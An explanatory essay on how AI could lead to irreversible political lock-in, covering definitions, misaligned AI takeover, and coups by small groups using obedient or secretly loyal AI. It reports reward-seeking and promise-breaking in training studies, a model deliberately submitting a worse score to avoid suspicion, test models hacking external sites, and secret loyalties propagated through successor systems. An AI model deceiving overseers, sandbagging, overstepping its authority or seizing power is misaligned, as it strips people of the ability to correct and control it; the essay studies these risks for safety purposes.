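# Causal pathways from AI development to irreversible political outcomes and lock-in

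## What lock-in means and what a pathway to it must show

Political lock-in through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI development will fix who governs a society, or by which values, for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online survey of the threat by the founder of the group Formation Research, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005. The idea starts from the fact that every government so far has depended on people. Soldiers and clerks can refuse orders, rulers grow old, and their heirs have their own ideas. If AI did these people's work, those sources of change might weaken or vanish. Writers disagree about whether control would end up with AI systems acting for themselves, a small group that AI obeys, a government already in office, or nobody in particular, if people lose their influence over the economy and the state.

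### An emergency that never ends

Suppose a cyberattack blacks out much of a country. The president blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The police and the army run largely on AI systems that put the president's orders ahead of the law when the two conflict. The president dissolves the legislature. Judges object and civil servants go on strike, but the AI systems keep carrying out the president's orders, and the president never gives up the emergency powers.

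The case is invented, though it splices together scenarios from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize a state. (In one of their scenarios the head of state stages the cyberattack.) Parts of it are familiar without any AI. On 30 March 2020 the Hungarian parliament gave Prime Minister Viktor Orbán the power to rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, a briefing from a research institute that measures democracy, recorded at the time. "Indefinitely" in such a law means that it sets no end date. That is a long way from permanent, and the distance becomes clearer once the president's story comes apart into its four links:

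1. AI changes. Machines become able to do the work of soldiers, police and officials.
2. An actor gains control. The president gets the machines to obey the presidency above the law.
3. The means of correction fail. Courts, elections, strikes, mutinies and foreign pressure no longer remove the president or reverse the decision.
4. The result persists. The arrangement outlives the crisis, the president and the first generation of machines.

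Each of these can happen without the next. An army can automate and still divide command of its machines among several people, one of the safeguards Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. A president can take emergency powers and then lose them in court. A regime can crush its opponents at home and still fall, as Nazi Germany did after 12 years.

Evidence for one link therefore does little to support the others. A demonstration that drones can replace infantry is evidence of the change in AI, but it doesn't show whether a court could still call off the drones. The coup report is mostly about how someone would gain control. It discusses indefinite rule briefly, as something coup leaders "could potentially" achieve by having AI systems preserve their goals. In other accounts, people lose control without anyone seizing it. The same links still apply, but the second is harder to date.

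### Three definitions, each with an awkward case

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on threats to humanity's whole future, describes the loss of that future as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. Ord considers the future locked in when key aspects of it have become "almost impossible to change". In a 2019 talk, Ord described the political version, a "world in chains" under a totalitarian regime that keeps itself going and leaves "no way out".

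It is hard to say for whom change must be impossible. The president in the example could call an election but never will. The AI systems guarding the palace could physically open the gates, but their makers designed them not to. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), the most detailed treatment of the subject, avoids Ord's definition because a test of what someone can change depends on whose options count. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

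Under their own definition, a feature of society becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose that before the coup, five forms of government each had a 20% chance of prevailing a million years from now, and that after it, one had a 96% chance and the others 1% each. The coup would then be a lock-in event, whether or not the president is free to resign. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random, so ordinary people's ignorance of where politics is heading does not count as uncertainty in this sense.

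This handles the stubborn president well, along with some less obvious cases. Human extinction counts as lock-in. So does a future in which independent groups settle space in different directions and can never again coordinate, which makes their disunity permanent. A locked-in outcome can also involve continuing change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the examples of a society stuck in cycles of boom and bust, and of whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. The dominant country's regime might change a great deal afterwards, but the long-run future could still depend on which country became dominant.

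Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the definition has a defect. A ruler might rashly fix a personal best guess about the good society, while another society might debate its constitution for two centuries, settle on one, and stay open to new arguments, though by then it is unlikely to find any. Uncertainty may fall by the same amount in both cases, but most people would call only the ruler's decision a lock-in. Explaining the difference requires looking at how each society made its decision and whether it can still revise it. The definition also implies that if autocracy was already almost certain to prevail, the president's coup locked in very little, however brutal it was.

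MacAskill calls their definition the best available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward, because nothing separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a modest one. MacAskill prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, if it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and if it changes how good one should expect that future to be. Lock-in is then a large amount of persistent path-dependence. These criteria exclude some awkward cases. A tyranny that lasted five thousand years, or about two hundred generations, would fail the test if civilisation lasts a hundred million years. An event that fixed the form of government for ever would also fail if nobody could predict whether it would help or harm human welfare.

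Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers a very similar choice when asking whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, and with which kind of probability. Some other uses of "lock-in" are further from the meaning used here. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" for dependence on AI systems that leaves people without skills of their own, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models the irreversible entrenchment of a belief among people and AI systems that trust one another too much. Either might help a political order last, but is not itself a political order.

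### How long the change has to last

In the social sciences, lock-in often means only that a change is expensive to undo. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) gives the example of railway gauge. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a commercial dispute over track width, and the Union victory in the American Civil War helped to spread the same gauge across the United States, where more than twenty incompatible gauges had been in use. Engineers could re-lay all of this track, but nobody wants to pay for it. A ministry that has handed its casework to a single AI supplier is in much the same position. To establish this kind of lock-in, it is enough to show that switching costs more than anyone will spend.

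The claim that a political order will outlast a human lifetime is much larger. Anyone who makes it about the president's regime has to explain how the regime would survive a succession, a serious economic slump and several replacements of its own machines while the means of correcting it stay broken. Whether the regime lasts eighty years or forever makes little practical difference to the people living under it. *Here Are The Pathways* sets its threshold at this end of the scale, requiring features that stay stable for centuries or longer.

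Other claims concern lock-in lasting millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set this as the minimum for what they call global value lock-in, where every powerful actor holds values from a much-reduced range and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They argue that AGI would make such stability technically feasible, which does not mean it is likely. Anyone claiming lock-in on this timescale has to account for every source of change, including rival powers, natural disasters and slow shifts in the AI systems' own goals.

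Which of these an argument needs depends on its conclusion. An argument for ranking political lock-in alongside human extinction needs a cosmic timescale, but an argument for preventing AI-enabled coups does not, since Davidson and colleagues regard the seizure of a state by a few people as deeply concerning in its own right. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues for the ranking. It holds that events short of existential catastrophe can have effects on astronomical timescales, and that people who care equally about all times should therefore try to influence the values and institutions that this century might lock in.

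MacAskill's argument would connect the shorter timescale to the longer one. A world government that can secure itself for only 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure 40 more. It would then have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", and the point of no return may come long before anyone has the technology for permanence. Seventeen such doubling periods add up to about 1.3 million years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period has roughly a 42% chance of surviving them all, and at 99% the figure is about 84%. Without the doubling, a million years contains 100,000 ten-year periods, and even a 99% chance of surviving each one leaves practically no chance of surviving them all. Each period in power must therefore secure a longer one at no greater risk. MacAskill describes how that might happen but does not measure whether it would.

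### Lock-in that people might want

Lock-in, under these definitions, is not necessarily bad. The machines that guard the president could instead ensure that elections happen on schedule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people might want to enshrine basic human rights for a very long time, and that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They think some stability of this sort may even be necessary to keep worse values from being locked in later.

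A lock-in technique works equally well whatever values its user holds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI systems that would refuse to help build a successor unless it carried the same guarantees, and warns that a technique able to lock in state sovereignty could also lock in malicious principles. Good intentions offer little protection either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had worse moral defects than today's, and that many people at the time would have seen no problem with that. In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill proposes making as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in, ideally during a "long reflection" in which humanity is safe and can debate its values. The long reflection would itself be a stable state, so it would lock in the conditions for debate.

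### Causes and chances

A cause is necessary if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the outcome. A contributing cause makes the outcome more likely, but need not be necessary or sufficient. Most of the important causes on these pathways are contributing causes. AI is not necessary for a coup, since Davidson and colleagues count more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. They argue that AI could remove a condition that has been necessary until now, the cooperation of enough people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI is not sufficient for lock-in, because stable institutions might take further time to develop. They think it may not be necessary either, because AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

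Some data suggest that states of emergency contribute to democratic erosion. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if 4 democracies in 100 eroded in an ordinary year (an invented figure), 7 in 100 would erode in a year of emergency. The comparison alone does not prove that emergencies cause the erosion, because a severe crisis could produce both, and a leader already seeking more power has every reason to declare an emergency.

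The probability of a whole pathway is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(lock-in by this path) = P(AI change) × P(control, given the AI change) × P(correction fails, given both) × P(persistence, given all three)

With made-up values of 80%, 10%, 50% and 20%, the answer is 0.8%. The word "given" matters because the historical rate at which dictators fall comes from dictators who needed human soldiers, and it may be a poor guide to one who does not. Similarly, an argument that AGI would make permanent institutions feasible is conditional on AGI and concerns only the last term, not how likely anyone is to get that far.

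The causes that contribute to these terms fall into four groups. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, and every pathway depends on them. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misuse means people do harm with AI that obeys them, here by gaining or keeping illegitimate power. Social transition covers the changes in work and institutions that follow when AI replaces people. Those people lose their economic leverage, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that they then lose their political influence.

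A single history can involve causes from several of these groups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only appear to be loyal. The coup begins as misuse and might well succeed for a while, until the systems take power for themselves.

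## The view that misaligned AI takes control for itself

AI systems could also take power without the help of a human coup leader. People who worry about AI takeover mostly picture a company that accidentally gives a system the wrong goals while trying to make a useful product, with no politician plotting a coup. Paul Christiano, who co-created the method of training language models on human feedback, described the end point in a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026). In his description, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" as humans do now, and even the US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. In terms of the four links, an actor has gained control and the means of correction have failed, but this doesn't establish that the arrangement would last.

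### From a test score to a government

The pathway begins with how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Developers don't write the intended goal into the model, so it can learn a different one that also scores well. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right, and the researchers couldn't see from its scores that it was ignoring the coin. Language models can learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly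 like one that shares their intentions, so the developers can't use good scores to tell which they have.

People then give the systems authority because that gets the work done faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and a co-author argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They compare the strain on decision-makers to living through the past hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A defence ministry could require an official to approve every decision, but it would risk falling behind a rival that did not. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay on AI that cares mainly about doing well in training and tests, focuses on the handover of AI development. Systems with the wrong goals would then help build and check their successors.

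A quirk of training becomes a political problem because control is useful for almost any goal. In a hypothetical example, an AI system running a national power grid has come to pursue a nonpolitical goal, low reported outage figures. Ministers can retrain the system, replace it or change how the country counts outages, and any of these might worsen the figures. A system able to stop the ministers would therefore achieve its goal better by doing so. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that the same means serve very different final goals. The argument applies only to a system that pursues results beyond its immediate task and has a better chance of securing them by force than by cooperating. A weak system does much better by cooperating, but Redwood Research claims that this could change as systems grow more capable, even if people could easily satisfy their goals.

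An AI that ruled could also stay in power more easily than a human ruler, since it could store exact copies of itself and use them to check whether its goals had changed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and others have estimated the probability of this chain of events by multiplying together a probability for each step.

### All at once or piece by piece

In the sudden version, the AI systems share a goal that requires power over the whole world, and they behave well until they can win. Redwood Research calls such a system a "classic schemer". The political break would come on a particular day, when the drones and police systems in the president's country stopped taking orders from the president and ignored the supreme court. Everybody would know that something had gone wrong, but by then nobody could correct it.

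In the piecemeal version, people lose control gradually rather than on a single day. It might start with AI doing work that looks better than it is. An AI that cares only about what people can check will neglect what they can't, and Redwood Research argues that safety research and strategy are much harder to check than progress in AI capabilities. The developers could end up with powerful systems and safety plans that are impressive only on the surface. They would keep approving decisions while understanding them less and less.

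Goals might also spread from one running copy of an AI to others. Redwood Research gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X as the trait passed from one conversation to the next. If one copy took up an ambitious goal during a long assignment, shared notes and memory could carry it to the rest. From outside, this might look like people gradually losing influence to machines, but the machines would be pursuing a goal of their own.

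The two versions call for different warnings. A sudden takeover gives people a clear reason to act but may leave them no time to do so. A piecemeal one could leave years in which a government might still withdraw the systems' authority, but somebody would have to persuade it that there was a problem, and officials who rely on AI for their reports about AI would find it hard to make that case.

### Misalignment as an obstacle to dictators

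Misalignment also makes it harder for people to seize power using AI. If nobody knows how to make AI reliably obedient, the president in the earlier example can't count on the machines, and the coup might fail or never begin. But this may not prevent lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the result would be rule by AI rather than the status quo. An AI army that ignores the president would have no particular reason to obey parliament either.

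The argument holds only if the disobedient systems are capable of ruling. If a regime's AI were merely unreliable, it would have a software problem, and its leaders might go back to human officers, who can refuse orders. Misalignment therefore protects the status quo only while AI is too weak to govern, or if people notice the fault before they hand over command.

Misalignment also does not reliably stop humans from taking power. An AI that wants something trivial, such as a high score, is easy to bribe, and Redwood Research warns that people trying to take power could exploit this. A general with no access to the training process could promise AI guards the reward they want in return for their help, and could easily keep the promise. So misalignment makes some dictatorships harder to establish and others easier, while raising the chance of rule by AI.

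Takeover also differs from human extinction because it would probably leave a civilisation in place, governed by AI. In the Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Regarding takeover as a disaster for the very long run therefore means judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers will think so, but sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while refusing to judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China. Someone who doubts that anybody can predict the long-run value of different human governments should have the same doubts about government by AI.

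### What the 2026 studies measured

The best experimental evidence concerns the first step in the pathway, the claim that training produces goals nobody intended. Højmark and colleagues, of the AI testing group Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied saved snapshots (checkpoints) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model's conduct depended on what it believed about its grader. They could not simply tell it what the grader liked, because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. Instead, they wrote many fake articles, papers and textbooks and trained two copies of the same checkpoint on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

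Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The longer account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the results:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
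| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any fake documents. The documents mainly showed that a belief about the grader was enough to make the checkpoint honest. This is only partly encouraging, because it leaves open how the checkpoint would behave without a grader.

Other tests make it less likely that the documents simply made the model more suggestible. Højmark and colleagues repeated the exercise with harmless choices of coding style, pitting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while the results of comparisons between the other authorities changed comparatively little. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average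 of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

The finding may not generalize. In December a member of the forum LessWrong tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear. The difference might be due to the model, the kind of training or the amount of training, and comparing two models isn't enough to tell which.

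One theory of why the trend might appear is that working out what the grader rewards earns reward in every training environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical toy model, turns this into the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is diverse enough. For each tenfold drop in its starting rate, the diversity needed for it to dominate rises by a roughly constant factor.

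Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework, tested on several models and training set-ups, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It, too, predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Like the o3 experiment, this work supports the first step of the pathway, because it could explain how an unintended motive spreads through a model during training. It does not address whether the model could gain political office or control of an army.

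People can't correct behaviour they don't know about, and models have sometimes hidden what they did. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own documentation, in which the company's Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Still, the Mythos model was hiding a test result, whereas a regime that wanted to survive would have to defeat courts, voters and rival states.

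OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 that models running internal cybersecurity tests had hacked external sites on several occasions. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, observes that this could be a sign of models slipping out of control or of careless security and testing. Either reading fits what happened. The incidents do support the claim that AI systems can act beyond the authority people meant to give them, though breaking into a website during a hacking exercise is still far from running a government ministry.

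### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano thinks the remaining gap could close quickly. Christiano opened the Toronto lectures by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and called this the most important sentence. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) reports the estimate of about 10% for the first of those years. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports an estimate near 50% for all three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. If the 10% rests on the same condition, the risk in the two later years would have to average about 25% a year.

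On joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano later said that the previous three to six months had looked roughly like what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen", according to Gibbs (2026) in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. These warnings about the AI industry come from someone who knows the technology very well and helps oversee one of the companies involved. However, none of the experiments above yields, or could yield, a figure of 10% or 50%.

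A sceptic can accept all those experiments and still reject the forecast, because cheating on a task does not show a lasting political aim. A model that breaks a promise to finish some code is at most seeking a good score for it, and may not be seeking even that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score by unintended means. For example, an AI-controlled boat in a racing game spun in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. Conversely, a model might seek reward but refrain from cheating only because it expects the grader to catch it. How often a model cheats is therefore a poor guide to its motives, especially political ones.

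Redwood Research grants much of this. An AI that wants high scores is easy to satisfy, so it has little need to overthrow anyone. It cares only about its current task, and would inform on another copy of itself if that earned a reward. It also tends to reveal itself early, because it can't wait years to take what it wants. It therefore lacks the patience and common cause that a conspiracy to rule a country needs.

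The reply is that these motives might change. An unambitious AI could end up serving somebody's ambition through either the copies that spread an ambitious goal or the outsider who bribes the guards. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and doubts that wanting high scores would by itself lead an AI to take over the world. But it also doubts that a system capable of takeover would still have such modest wishes, since competition between goals may favour more ambitious ones.

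As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Their o3 experiment detects both motives but cannot distinguish between them, and only a model with the second already has a reason to care who is in charge. Developers who see a model cheat can train it to stop, but it may learn to cheat where they aren't looking instead. Redwood Research expects repeated training of this kind to favour longer-term and more ambitious motives, and thinks visible cheating is better used as evidence for slowing down.

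## The view that a small group takes control with obedient AI

Even if developers learn to prevent unintended goals, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, a small group of operators could use it to take control. Forethought's report "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers has spread power through society, and that obedient AI could end that dependence.

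Power today is unequal, but many people still hold some of it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and more than two billion live in electoral democracies. It also reports that no company earns even 1% of the world's income.

### Why a coup needs other people

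Another work titled *Extreme power concentration*, by a member of the group EuroSafeAI, maps the field for technical researchers. It follows Singh's book *Seizing Power* in treating a coup as a coordination game, where each player's best move depends on what the others will do. A colonel who hears of a plot wants above all to end up on the winning side, which is the side the other colonels expect to win.

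Suppose, with invented numbers, that backing a successful coup is worth 1 to a colonel, backing a failed one is worth −10 (prison, or worse), and staying in barracks is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, the colonel should join only when p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. The colonels will all stay in barracks if they expect one another to, because p is then low, and they will all join if they believe the coup has practically succeeded. The same officers with the same grievances can produce either result, which is why plotters have so often gone straight to the radio station to announce that they had already won.

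Recruiting also risks exposing the plot. If each person the plotters approach has a 5% chance of informing on them, the plot stays secret about 86% of the time with 3 recruits, but only about 13% with 40.

Mature democracies rarely have coups, or even attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. According to the EuroSafeAI map, autocrats protect themselves by counterbalancing, or setting one armed force to watch another. Democracies depend more on legitimacy, professional norms and giving many offices a veto. These protections all work by making people unwilling to go along with a plot, so they offer much less protection against a plotter who can use obedient AI in place of those people.

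Someone who commands enough obedient machines can attempt a coup without persuading or confiding in human officers, who would each weigh the risk to their careers and what other units were likely to do. The force needed may be well short of a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that stopped the rest from intervening. Officers in the remaining human regiments would still have to guess which side would win, but they would have strong evidence about the answer. Coordination would become a problem again only if the machines answered to several commanders, because each commander would have to weigh his own risks and guess what the others would do.

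This argument concerns AI far more capable than what existed when the coup report came out in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, cyber offence and strategic planning, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production might bring below $1, but they add that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at every task. This limit matters because as long as people supply a robot army's fuel, spare parts and transport, they can stop it by refusing to work.

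### Machines loyal to the person at the top

A leader might get obedient machines by asking for them. Davidson and colleagues give three scenarios, and in none of them does the leader have to be planning a coup at the time. In the first, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. In the second, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a stand-off with a rival. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. In the third, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but judges allow it under pressure from the president.

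According to the report, many people would insist that military AI should put the law first, but it is hard to define what that means. A head of state is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side. A robot guarding the palace would have to act while that dispute was unresolved. The report describes the military AI of its time as built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. Preventing a coup would instead require a system that sometimes refuses an order even when its commander insists that the order is legal.

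Generals have good reasons to dislike AI that can refuse orders. A machine that refuses an order could lose a battle, and an army of such machines would have a veto over elected politicians without any constitutional authority. An ambitious president could also use AI to draft legal arguments good enough to get the machines to comply. There is probably no rule that blocks every coup without also blocking some legitimate orders, and in wartime people would have to decide quickly which of those errors to risk.

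Scenarios in which a small group takes control with obedient AI are not evidence that this will happen. The motive is the easiest part to imagine, because leaders want loyal subordinates for ordinary reasons, such as getting their programme carried out. Whether legislatures, courts and suppliers would resist such leaders is an open question, and the answer depends on the country.

### Loyalties that nobody knows about

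A president can openly demand the army's loyalty, but the head of an AI company cannot. An executive could command the army only if its AI systems were secretly loyal, meaning they appeared to serve the institution that bought them while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think company executives are the most likely to attempt this, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try.

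The idea of secret loyalties has some experimental support. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until the conditions for acting on it are met. In 2025 the report judged such deception to be basic and easy to discover. It also thought that giving a prominent system a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because the work would take many skilled people. An executive would therefore need the cooperation of engineers, much as a coup plotter needs that of military officers, though on a smaller scale.

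AI could remove that obstacle in the same way. If AI systems do the company's research, no human engineer has to know the secret. An executive whose research systems are openly obedient could instruct them to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could do the same to the one after it. One compromised system could therefore be enough to compromise a whole workforce of its successors. Years later, one of those successors might be running drones for a defence ministry that has never dealt with the executive.

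A defence ministry would test the AI it bought, but by then the system may have been disloyal for several generations and could put great effort into passing. The report therefore recommends that outsiders audit models, training data and code much earlier, and that a company's security should hold even against its own top executives. It is hard to say whether auditors would succeed. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model's workings. Davidson and colleagues don't claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding it, and methods of detection will improve too.

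### When only a few people can use the best AI

Someone who cannot get the state's machines to obey might defeat them instead, but this would take AI much stronger than anyone else's. The report mentions hacking into automated forces to disable some units and take over others, and quickly designing and building a private arsenal without human workers who might alert the authorities. If everyone had equally strong AI, rivals could use theirs to stop this, so the danger depends on how unequal access is.

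Davidson and colleagues expect access to the best AI to narrow as rising development costs drive out smaller companies. AI that does AI research might then let the leader pull away from the rest, though how long such a lead would last is disputed. A government worried about terrorists or foreign rivals might also merge the remaining projects into one. A few firms already control much of the hardware. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures don't show that any one person could direct all that hardware, and renting computers to hundreds of rival customers does not give a firm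 the kind of power an army would.

Access could narrow inside a company as well. Until now, AI companies have needed hundreds of employees who work with the newest models every day and know what they can do. If AI takes over the research, perhaps only a few executives will still have a reason to use the models. They could ask for versions without safeguards or monitoring by arguing that such versions make them more productive, and few employees would be able to refuse. Outsiders might not know what the systems could do. When the report came out, companies had no duty to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

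Some of this concentration would result from sensible safety policy. A rule that denies criminals access to an AI system with expert hacking skills also denies access to the parliamentary opposition, the courts, journalists and most of the company's own staff. The report proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent institutions, but not with the public. This would lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of a leak, and the report doesn't quantify the tradeoff.

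### How the three combine

In the report's longest scenario, the US government merges frontier AI development into a single Project Prometheus in 2030 and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to the director. Then Reeves begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and an AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making every later system secretly loyal to Reeves. No outside body has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. The armed forces buy the systems, and when the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

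Each advantage helps Reeves get the next. The obedient research systems hide the loyalty, and exclusive access leaves the auditors with weaker systems. The hidden loyalty could then protect the exclusive access, since secretly loyal systems might deliberately perform badly for everyone else or give opponents misleading advice. Estimating the three separately and multiplying the results would therefore understate the risk. If each had an invented 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. But if open obedience raised the chance of hidden loyalties to 50%, and the two together raised the chance of exclusive access to 80%, the chance of all three would be 4%, forty times as high.

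The scenario is also weak because it needs a legislature that gives one official very broad authority and does not take it back, a military that buys everything from one source, and no rival project able to check the work. Governments could prevent any of these conditions with fairly ordinary measures. The report recommends buying military AI from several independent suppliers, and suggests that countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while gaining power. But it argues that some, such as limits on use that a supplier enforces technically, are outside the leader's control, and that many leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

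*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes to a takeover: subverting existing armed forces, building a private one, and autocratisation, in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Autocratisation resembles what elected strongmen already do, but with better propaganda and faster discovery of gaps in the constitution, and it could begin before anyone has robot soldiers. 80,000 Hours also published an interview with Hadshar about a future in which American elections carry on as usual while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else reads and believes. Voters elect the candidate who offers them the best material benefits, and they are content because they are getting rich. It would be hard to say when that country stopped being a democracy.

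### From one country to the whole world

Even a complete coup in a small country leaves the rest of the world free to oppose it. But Forethought's summary of the report raises the possibility that rapid progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over the others. Whoever controlled that country would be close to controlling the world. The best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might then be to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI, and so take over its lead instead of having to build one. In 2025 the report identified that country as the United States, with China a possible successor.

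This adds the demanding condition that the leading country be far enough ahead to overpower nuclear-armed states with strong reasons to resist, and that it stay ahead during the confusion of its own coup. Without that lead, a plotter who took full control of the US government could still end up as one dictator among several.

A small group could also take control without a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would happen to the first project that builds AGI, assuming developers can align it. The project has to decide what the AGI will obey. It may well write a constitution for the AGI, but somebody has to interpret the unclear passages and approve amendments, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. The board would then have the final say over the AGI, and by default over whatever the AGI went on to build. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence,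 the project could gain such an advantage that it became a world government in practice. If the project were a private company, the likely danger would be autocracy under its chief executive.

Nobody in this account has to break a law or deceive an auditor. The decisive choice is who can amend a technical document, and it might be made years before anyone outside the project thinks of the board as a political body. But this route works only if the jump to superintelligence is large and fast and the host government does not intervene first. A state that saw a company approaching that kind of power could seize its computers or put its own officials on the board, in which case a world government would still form, but with a different person in charge.

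### Which routes look likeliest

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The essay, from Forethought's newsletter, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 26 November under the pseudonym nonplus. Its threshold covers not only a single dictator but also a group the size of China's Politburo, which had 24 members when the Communist Party chose it in 2022.

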